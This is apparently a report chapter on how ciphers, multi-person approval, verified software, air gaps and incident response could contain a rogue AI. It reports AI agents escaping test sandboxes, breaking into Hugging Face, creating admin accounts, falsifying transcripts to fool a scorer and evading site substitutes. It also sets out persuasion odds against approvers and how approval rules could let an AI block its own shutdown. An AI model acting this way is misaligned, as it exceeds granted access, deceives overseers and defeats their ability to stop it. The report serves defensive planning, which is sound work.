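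Hardly anybody uses these schemes, though. AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored data and internet traffic, has held up far better. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack that an AI model found on a weakened version of AES. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* reports that the attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and runs 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, but is still impractical. An 800-fold speedup is equivalent to shortening the key by less than ten bits.

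The same model did more harm to HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, experts had examined HAWK for more than two years, and the model found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had noticed. It recovers the key in under four hours on a small version of HAWK meant as a challenge for codebreakers.

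Anthropic announced a more worrying result on 30 November 2026. One of its unreleased models had found a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards that governments are now adopting. The algorithm poses no practical threat at present. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, similarly says that the new attack takes vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks that are already hopeless.

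The result weakens a fallback, because if cryptographers scaled these schemes up in a certain way, the schemes' resistance to quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG also expects somebody to improve the attack soon. The attack exploits extra algebraic structure that makes the schemes efficient. The same research made less efficient schemes without that structure look stronger, and Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of this broad family of encryption.

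People who expect a far more capable attacker therefore have reason to prefer plain ciphers with long keys, and one-time pads where they can deliver them, to schemes that depend on mathematical structure. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery does not break them all.

Defenders can also get useful help from an AI they do not trust. If it claims to have broken a cipher, anyone can run its program and check whether it recovers the key. But if it reports finding no flaw, they cannot verify that, and a misaligned AI might be hiding one.

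### Persuading the people who hold the keys

An AI that cannot guess a key can still try to persuade someone to reveal it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", a way around a protocol without breaking it. They argue that persuasion may fail or expose the AI, and that defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to approve an action or by dividing a secret among them.

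Researchers have now partly measured how good AI is at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

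The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and researched them for about eight hours. Forty-three of them then spent about eight more hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but it still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

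That gap closed completely when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 50 words every 90 seconds, the pace the coached debaters had managed. It normally sent almost 300 words at a time with practically no delay. Under the limit, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

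In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The effects faded. The AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was too small to detect after about four and a half months. This fading would not hinder an AI that needed someone to act only once, such as by opening a door, though it would hinder one that needed lasting supporters.

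None of this shows how often an AI could persuade a trained guard to break a rule. The participants were paid volunteers who had little at stake and were dealing with strangers. In informal role-plays from 2002 onwards, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pretended to be a confined AI and talked several people into releasing him, but the players kept the conversations secret, so the role-plays are poor evidence. The experiments do support one simple safeguard, a fixed device that limits how much text an AI can send and how fast. This would probably make the AI less persuasive, but the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, and the device would work only on channels that people control.

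Requiring several people to agree reduces the risk much more, at least on paper. Suppose an AI has a probability of 0.2 of persuading any one person, and three people must all agree before it gets what it wants. If their decisions are independent, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. But if the AI can approach 100 separate trios without anybody noticing, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

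1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.55

With five people in each group instead of three, the AI's chance of success over 100 attempts falls to about 3 per cent. Detection helps about as much. Suppose anyone who refuses has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the approach, and the first report ends the campaign. If the AI always approaches all three members of a group, each attempt has a 22 per cent chance of ending in a report. Its overall chance of success is then about 3.5 per cent, however many trios there are. Using groups of five without reporting is slightly more effective than this over 100 attempts, but over 1,000 attempts the AI's chance of success rises to about 27 per cent.

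The assumption of independence is less likely to hold. Three colleagues may all believe the same forged order from their director. If that happens in one attempt in ten, the attacker's chance of success per attempt rises from 0.8 per cent to nearly 11 per cent. The approvers should therefore work for different organisations, get their information from different sources and, where possible, meet in person.

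Dividing a secret involves another trade-off. Cryptographers can split a key into five parts so that any three restore it, but two reveal nothing, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. If each holder is reachable 90 per cent of the time, at least three of the five are available 99 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent if three specific holders are required. But the AI can also choose among the five. If it has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each holder, its chance of persuading enough of them rises from 0.8 per cent to 5.8 per cent.

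These rules can also work in the AI's favour. If three officials must all agree before anyone can shut a data centre down, the AI needs only one of them to refuse. If it has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each official, independently of the others, it has a 49 per cent chance of preventing the shutdown. It makes sense to require many approvals to give an AI more access, and few to take access away.

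### Objections to the RAND proposal

Human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards on RAND's list. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap into an Iranian nuclear plant, and criminals get round encryption every day by deceiving the people who use it. This is a good reason to reject the RAND report's suggestion that many existing safeguards might keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent AI. It is a weaker argument against the underlying limits, because these attackers exploited mistakes in how people had built or used the systems, rather than guessing a 256-bit key or solving a properly used one-time pad. AI models did the same in ten of the 14 full-strength breaks in *CryptanalysisBench*. A superintelligence would presumably find more such mistakes, so the limits help only to the extent that people can remove those mistakes.

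The RAND report also proposes restricting bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave a system. Critics reply that an AI may need very little, but the amount it needs depends on what it is sending. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes, while a one-terabyte copy of the AI itself would take about 250,000 years. Restricting bandwidth can therefore keep a large model from copying itself out, but it cannot stop a short secret from leaking or a brief, well-chosen message from reaching an accomplice.

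Timing is a more serious problem. Engineers would have to test these safeguards repeatedly, which could take years, and AI might improve too quickly for that. Such work can be slow, as the replacement of older encryption shows. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, but according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, American agencies have until the end of 2030 to start using them to exchange keys on their most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* accepts that people must develop the necessary tools long before a crisis. A few measures are much quicker. A government could introduce a three-person rule or deliver one-time pads to its main command posts within weeks.

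Critics also doubt that layers of guards could protect everything dangerous, from weapons and laboratories to water supplies and self-driving cars. Simple arithmetic supports their doubt. If 10,000 sites each relied on a group of three with a 0.8 per cent chance of giving in, an AI that tried them all undetected would get into about 80 on average. Multi-person approval suits a small number of sites where a breach would be catastrophic, and it works better if governments first reduce the number of such sites and the number of people with access to them.

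Governments may not guard potential targets if they doubt that a rogue AI will ever appear. But the proposal's critics acknowledge that guarding targets works against any attacker, including a criminal with an obedient AI or a freely available model whose user has removed its safety training. RAND describes investments that are worthwhile whether or not a new risk materialises as "no regret", and better protection for laboratories and power stations fits that description.

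The hardest objection to answer is that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought to guard against. It would still need materials, energy and time for experiments, but nobody has shown that these needs would limit it enough to keep people safe. Physical law permits many ways to kill people. Ciphers and approval rules protect only information and access to machines, so they could help keep an AI out of a laboratory's computers but would not protect anyone from a pathogen it had already released.

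## Can software be made secure enough to keep an advanced AI out?

When AI models broke full-strength ciphers in the tests by Fluri and colleagues, the fault was usually in the code, not the mathematics. Many attacks on other software also depend on a program doing something its programmers did not intend. Engineers have several ways to remove such mistakes or limit their damage, none of which needs machine learning. The strongest is formal verification, but engineers have applied it to only a few programs, and nearly all other software relies on weaker measures.

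### What each measure removes

A program in an older language such as C can write data beyond the memory it has reserved, and an attacker who controls that data may be able to take over the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent this in ordinary code. Microsoft estimated in 2019 that about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024.

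Memory-safe languages do not prevent errors of logic. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular on an OpenAI model, describes three previously unknown flaws that the model found in real products. Two were memory errors, one in a widely used database and one in part of a common browser, and a memory-safe language would probably have prevented both. The third was a logic error that let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

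Two other measures limit what an attacker gains from a flaw without removing it. Least privilege gives each person and program only the access their work requires. Sandboxing runs a program inside an enclosure that limits which files and devices it can reach. Irregular switched off the browser's sandbox for its test, but in normal use an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Because these measures force an attacker to find several flaws in a row, they also make the other measures more valuable.

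Some chips also make memory errors harder to exploit. Apple built such a protection into its M5 processor, but the security firm Calif says its researchers got past it with help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They found the flaws on 25 April 2026 and had complete control of a test machine by 1 May. Such protections give less assurance than a programming language that prevents these errors.

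Patching fixes only flaws that defenders know about, so it doesn't help against those known only to the attacker. It also protects only machines whose owners install the patch.

### How a proof works

Formal verification covers every possible input, including those no tester would think of. For example, engineers might verify a device that limits how much text an AI can send to the people guarding it. They begin with a specification, a precise statement of what the device must do, which in this case is to transmit at most 300 characters between two ticks of its clock.

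They then write the program. It keeps a running total of the characters it has sent. When a message of n characters arrives, the program transmits it only if

sent + n ≤ 300

and otherwise discards it. After each transmission it adds n to the total, and every 90 seconds the clock ticks and the total goes back to zero.

The proof shows that the total can never exceed 300. The total starts at zero, and each tick resets it to zero. Discarding a message leaves it unchanged, and the program transmits a message only after checking that the total will stay at 300 or below. The program does nothing else, so no sequence of messages, however long or cleverly chosen, can push the total over the limit.

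Finally, the argument goes through a proof checker, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of a short list of logical rules. The checker can catch mistakes that a human reader misses, and the argument above may contain one. If the device stores numbers in 16 bits, it can count only to 65,535 before starting again from zero. Suppose it has sent 100 characters and a message of 65,500 arrives. The sum should be 65,600, but the device calculates 64 and transmits the whole message. A checker that uses the device's real arithmetic would reject the proof at that step.

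### seL4 and the helicopter

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can reach, so an attacker who takes it over usually controls the whole machine. A microkernel contains only the functions that must be in the kernel, and separate programs with fewer privileges do the rest. Heiser estimates in *seL4* that a conventional kernel is about a thousand times the size of a microkernel.

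Researchers in Australia completed the main proof in 2009, showing that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, did what the specification required. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Testing had already found 16 errors in the C code, and verification found another 144. Later proofs showed that the kernel prevents programs from reading or altering one another's data without permission, and extended the guarantee from the C code to the machine code that the processor runs.

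DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested whether verified components and memory-safe code would protect a real vehicle. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) ran from 2012 to 2017 and began with a small quadcopter that a red team of professional hackers could take over. After engineers rebuilt the quadcopter's software this way, the red team had six weeks and full access to the source code but could not break in.

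The engineers then moved on to the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They put seL4 on its mission computer and divided the rest of the software into compartments, so that unverified programs could keep running without reaching anything critical. DARPA gave the red team full control of the compartment that ran the camera, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The hackers could crash that compartment, but could not break out of it or disturb the flight. In a 2017 demonstration, the helicopter flew safely while hostile software attacked it from the camera and from an infected USB stick.

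HACMS shows that engineers can protect an existing machine by verifying a small part of it and confining the rest. However, the attackers were people with weeks to work, and an advanced AI might try far more ideas. The proof guarantees that no sequence of inputs can make the verified code violate its specification, so the AI would have to look for something the proof does not cover.

### What the proof leaves out

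The specification may be wrong. The text limiter's specification allows 300 characters between ticks, so an AI could send 300 just before a tick and 300 just after it, getting 600 through in a couple of seconds. The program would still meet its specification, even though its owners wanted to allow only 300 characters in any 90-second period.

The same thing has happened on a much larger scale. In 2017 two researchers in Belgium showed that attackers could read traffic on many Wi-Fi networks, even though other researchers had published a proof that the procedure for setting up the encryption was secure. The proof was correct, but it did not cover the point when a device starts using the encryption key.

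Proofs about software also hold only if the hardware behaves as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in most modern processors that let one program read data belonging to another. No proof about the program alone could have ruled out these leaks. A verified kernel still executes commands from anyone with the right credentials, so an AI that persuades an administrator to log in for it does not need to break the kernel.

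Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, accepts that even a superintelligence could not break properly verified software directly. He thinks the proof leaves defenders with the smaller job of protecting its assumptions. For the helicopter, that means guarding the processor, the specification and the people with passwords, rather than defending against millions of possible inputs. This helps defenders, although a superintelligence might find an assumption that nobody realised they had made.

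### Can people trust a proof that an AI wrote?

Verifying the 8,700 lines of the seL4 kernel took twenty person-years. That is too much labour for most software, but AI could do much of it. A misaligned AI might try to slip in a flaw, but a proof checker applies the same test whoever wrote the proof. People therefore do not have to trust the author or understand the proof, which for seL4 is 200,000 lines long. They do have to read the statement that the AI claims to have proved, make sure that the AI has not added convenient assumptions, and confirm that the program they install is the one in the proof. These checks are slow, since seL4's specification alone is about 4,900 lines, but they take far less work than reading the proof.

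The proof checker may itself have bugs. The developers of Coq, one of the most widely used checkers, reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. Such a bug could let someone prove a false statement, so an AI that wanted to deceive its overseers would have a strong reason to look for such bugs. People who write proofs by hand rarely trigger them by accident, so a long record of honest use is only weak evidence that a checker would withstand an attack.

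Defenders can protect well against bugs in a proof checker by keeping its trusted core very small and by using several checkers. The core of the HOL Light checker is only about 400 lines long, so a few experts can read all of it. If separate teams write checkers in different languages, a false proof has to exploit a bug in each one. This does not help if the teams share a mistake about the logic, but that is much less likely than a programming error. Checking proofs is safer than asking a second AI whether the first one's code looks sound, because the second AI could be misaligned too.

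### How far AI attackers have come

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack whole networks by using simulated ones, which it calls cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's results on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty.

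By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model had also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment. AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research, with a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. AISI spent five months building it and did not plant any route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design and found no complete route. AISI had expected that no public model would solve it in 2026.

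| Range | Model | Complete successes | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated protection only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Automated protection only |
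| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated protection only |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this approach on its earlier ranges.

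Several things made Zero Energy easier than it should have been. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start, though they had no passwords. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest patches. But Zero Energy had none of the old equipment or careless users found in real networks. The NCSC thinks it may have been more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

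The absence of defenders matters more. Nobody was there to disconnect a machine when an alert went off, and Irregular's results suggest that doing so could have made a difference. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than its predecessor at breaking in, but almost the same at avoiding detection (52 per cent, compared with 51). A security team that responds within an hour might therefore stop an attack that takes 15 hours. But if nobody is on duty from Friday evening to Monday morning, the network is unattended for about 60 hours, which is longer than the median run of either Astra model.

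Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. It solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the "elite" category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nevertheless places both Astra models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It defines a Critical model as one that can break into many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

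These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "hardened" has no standard meaning. Zero Energy was a well-configured network of Windows machines, and Windows is too large for anyone to have verified. The range shows that good configuration and automated monitoring no longer keep the best models out when nobody responds. It is not evidence against the security of a system like the one on the helicopter, where an attacker who starts inside still cannot get any further.

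### Arguments for attackers and for defenders

Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do. The arguments for defenders are that they outnumber attackers, design the network, and can watch it, add resources to it and recover from damage. Attackers have to get through every layer, which takes time. They also risk escalating the conflict and lack legitimacy. The arguments for attackers are that a single success may be enough, targets are easy to find, and attackers choose the victim, the moment and the goal. Defenders also face more bureaucracy, have to keep their systems running reliably, and have weaknesses that are both systematic and systemic.

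Lohn then considers how each argument would change as AI improves, from today's fallible assistants to systems limited only by mathematics and physics. He concludes that no single answer covers the whole field, and he calls his assessments preliminary.

Several of the defenders' advantages look weaker against a rogue AI than against a human enemy. Concerns about escalation or legitimacy might not restrain it, and it could copy itself until it outnumbered the defenders. But the defenders would still control the network. They decide which machines connect, what software runs on them and how much data can leave, and an outside AI can't change those decisions without first breaking into a system or persuading someone. Non-learning tools add more to this control than to the defenders' other advantages, but only if the defenders use it.

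### Organisations that fall behind

Many organisations do not use the security measures already available. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish a few "leading-edge" companies, which can afford the newest defences, from "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software and small security teams. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

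Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect was sometimes reasonable, because skilled attackers were scarce and most small firms were not worth their time. Suppose that breaking into a firm costs a criminal $10,000 in labour and works half the time. The attack pays only if a success brings in more than $20,000. If an AI can make the attempt for $168 with the same chance of success, that threshold falls to $336. The real cost would be higher, since Zero Energy did not require the models to get in from outside or hide from a security team. But even at ten times the cost, many neglected firms would become worth attacking.

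A rogue AI might have more use for a small company's computers than for its money. It could store a copy of itself on a badly run server, or use that server to break into the systems of a better-protected customer.

Attackers can rely on familiar methods. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC found a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks on British organisations since September 2026, and that all of them used flaws that were already public. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* adds that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of these, deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts, would work even against software with no flaws.

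### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

Defenders can also use AI to search for flaws. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, seven teams built automated systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in software. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws (77 per cent), up from 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier, and repaired 43 at about $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The other 27 remained open, including 11 that the systems had found.

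Discovery has sped up a great deal since then. In 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview, roughly four times the usual number for a year, according to the industry newsletter Resilient Cyber. An Anthropic manager claimed that the company's partners had used the model to find "many thousands" of serious flaws within weeks, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple's Flagship Security Feature*. Sceptics replied that outsiders could verify only about 40 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as the work of Anthropic's researchers. The two figures count different things, since the larger one rests on estimated severity and companies often keep a flaw out of the catalogue until they have repaired it. The Firefox number is better evidence because Mozilla shipped the repairs.

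Schneier (2026), a security technologist, expects the number of newly found flaws to keep rising, then fall as AI systems run out of flaws to find. That would eventually favour defenders if programmers do not add new flaws as quickly as old ones are found. He also warns that AI can work out from a patch which flaw it repairs and how to exploit that flaw, so as soon as a patch is released, attackers may be able to target people who have not installed it.

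Most people delay installing security fixes. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that owners fully repaired only 54 per cent of serious flaws in firewalls and other devices at the edge of company networks over the year, and took a median of 32 days. The NCSC now tells organisations to repair exposed systems within hours. This is difficult for equipment that cannot stop during the day, such as some hospital scanners and water pumps. Automatic updates would shorten the delay, but they also give great power to whoever controls the update server, so the server would be an attractive target for a rogue AI.

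### A few systems or all of them

Existing methods can make a small critical system very secure. One example is a controller that cuts the power to a data centre when it receives a valid order. It needs a few thousand lines of code and one communication link, and its specification might fit on a few pages. One organisation owns it and can replace the hardware if somebody discovers a fault. Engineers could run it on a verified kernel, write the rest of the software in a memory-safe language and have outsiders attack it for months. An AI would probably do better attacking the operators or the power supply than the software.

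Verifying the world's installed software would be much harder. At seL4's rate, a conventional kernel of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, and the real figure would be higher because the effort tends to grow faster than the code. AI might remove most of that labour, but it could not so easily supply the specifications, since nobody has written down exactly what a web browser or a hospital records system should do in every case. Owners would then have to replace their existing systems, and many still run equipment that no longer receives updates. The NCSC advises replacing exposed systems of that kind or taking them offline.

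According to Help Net Security, the NCSC expects openly downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. No government could replace most of its country's software by then. It could instead replace the software in a few hundred systems that must not fail, such as grid controls and the locks on dangerous laboratories, and confine everything else so that a break-in does not spread to them. The HACMS engineers took the same approach inside one helicopter.

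A rogue AI could secure its own computers in the same way, and might do it better. Anyone can download seL4, and an AI that writes proofs well could verify much of the software it runs. Many of the weaknesses on Lohn's list come from how human organisations work. An AI that controls 1,000 servers could patch them all within minutes, because it wouldn't need a committee's approval or have to avoid disrupting customers. People trying to regain control of those servers might then have to disconnect their network cables or power supplies.

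## Can a rogue AI be cut off before it spreads?

Pulling out a network cable takes a few seconds, but somebody first has to notice that something is wrong, work out which cable to pull and have permission to pull it. When attackers break into a company's computers, responders usually work in this order: detect the intrusion, find out who is behind it, isolate the affected machines, cancel any passwords and keys the attacker may hold, switch machines off if necessary, and rebuild from clean copies. None of these steps requires machine learning. They work best against a rogue AI while it still runs only on computers whose owners want to stop it.

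In 2026 several AI companies had to take these steps against their own systems. The best-documented case began when OpenAI tested how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, and ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
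| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have administrator control of a shared internal service, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
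| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and starts shutting them down |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down the whole family of models behind most of the attack, then find one more version |

METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, sent two investigators to OpenAI for six days, along with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked so that they could fool it.

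### Noticing the problem and finding its source

Detection requires records that the AI can't alter and people with the authority to act on them. OpenAI noticed warning signs in May and June. Its staff traced the June alert to the right test but let the test continue. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led to the shutdown came eleven days later.

Staff may let a suspicious test continue simply because they get too many false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, one of them is dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions. Staff get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm stops an expensive experiment, they will be under pressure to ignore most alarms.

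OpenAI detected its next escape much sooner. After July it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 20 September a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access, and it reached an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

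Fast alerts depend on accurate records, and accounts differ on how reliable the records from July were. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, mostly in small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both found that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and found little or no sign that they wanted to deceive people. METR and Redwood later found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weakness, but the two groups had not verified the fix, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

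A data diode is a fixed device that can protect part of a computer's logs. The link has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the computer can send logs out but nothing can come back. An AI that took over the computer could send false entries from then on, but it could not use the link to erase earlier ones.

Finding out who is responsible (attribution) needs evidence from several places. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but still did not know which model was behind them. The answer came when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and both companies had found the same outside account in their records.

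People can also wrongly attribute an incident to an AI. After disruptions at Microsoft, the US aviation authority and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the American homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

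Hugging Face did not need to know who the attacker was to lock it out. But the lockout did not stop OpenAI's agents from running, and on 19 July some of them gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### Air gaps and divided networks

Several barriers held in July. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. Limited permissions stopped another agent from reading more of Hugging Face's secrets. Agents also took over a customer's unprotected application on Modal, a cloud service, but Modal says the isolation between its customers stayed intact.

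The barrier around shared services failed. The test computers had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Both connections were permitted, but together they gave the test computers internet access they were not supposed to have.

Every extra service adds to this risk. Suppose a test computer can reach ten services, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that opens a way out. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Flaws were much more common than this at OpenAI. After July it kept only some connections, for purposes such as logging and authentication, and had its own agents attack them. The agents found flaws that gave limited internet access in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI,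 blocks internet access over security risks*.

OpenAI repaired these flaws and on 1 October resumed training its most advanced models without internet access. The agents now practise on stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the attacking agents had escaped from virtual machines, software enclosures that let several users share one computer, and had found a way to signal to one another through a shared processor. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and now monitors for attempts to collaborate. Separate computers with no cable between them would remove the shared processor but cost more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier security changes added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training.

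An air gap isolates a system further, but staff have to carry in updates and data by hand, and someone has to check that no contractor has left a modem or wireless card in place. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an air-gapped Iranian nuclear plant. People, drives and spare parts still cross an air gap, so guards have to check them too.

Most organisations can't disconnect everything, so they use segmentation, which divides a network into zones with a few controlled connections between them. This slows an intruder only if the zones don't share credentials. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, partly because a single stolen credential gave access to many systems.

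Some barriers failed because of a wrong setting. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. OpenAI describes a similar error at the security company Irregular, which gave models internet access in tests that were supposed to be offline. A simple program could catch many such mistakes by trying to reach the internet from inside the enclosure before each test and cancelling the test if it connects.

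Blocking one route may also lead an agent to look for another. In October, the company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. About 40 of them probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, which noticed the activity. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that when researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitute and got back to the real server. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

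### Keys, power and clean copies

Revoking credentials means cancelling every password and digital key the AI might have, preferably all at once, because the AI can use any that still work to make more. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, but on 20 July its responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Agents in one test had also found key material left behind by earlier agents, which let them issue themselves new credentials.

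A hardware security module, a sealed device that signs credentials without revealing its key, makes this kind of theft harder. An AI that controls a computer might still use it to get the module to sign something, but once people disconnect that computer, the AI has no copy of the key to use elsewhere. The same device would help an AI that had gained control of a network, because the AI could cancel every human account and keep the only module that can issue new ones.

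Cutting the power works even when an AI controls all the software on a machine. Responders need to know where the machine is and have someone there who is willing to act. They also have to disconnect the building's backup batteries and diesel generators, which would otherwise keep the computers running. The order to cut power must not depend on a system that the AI can change or that may break, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September.

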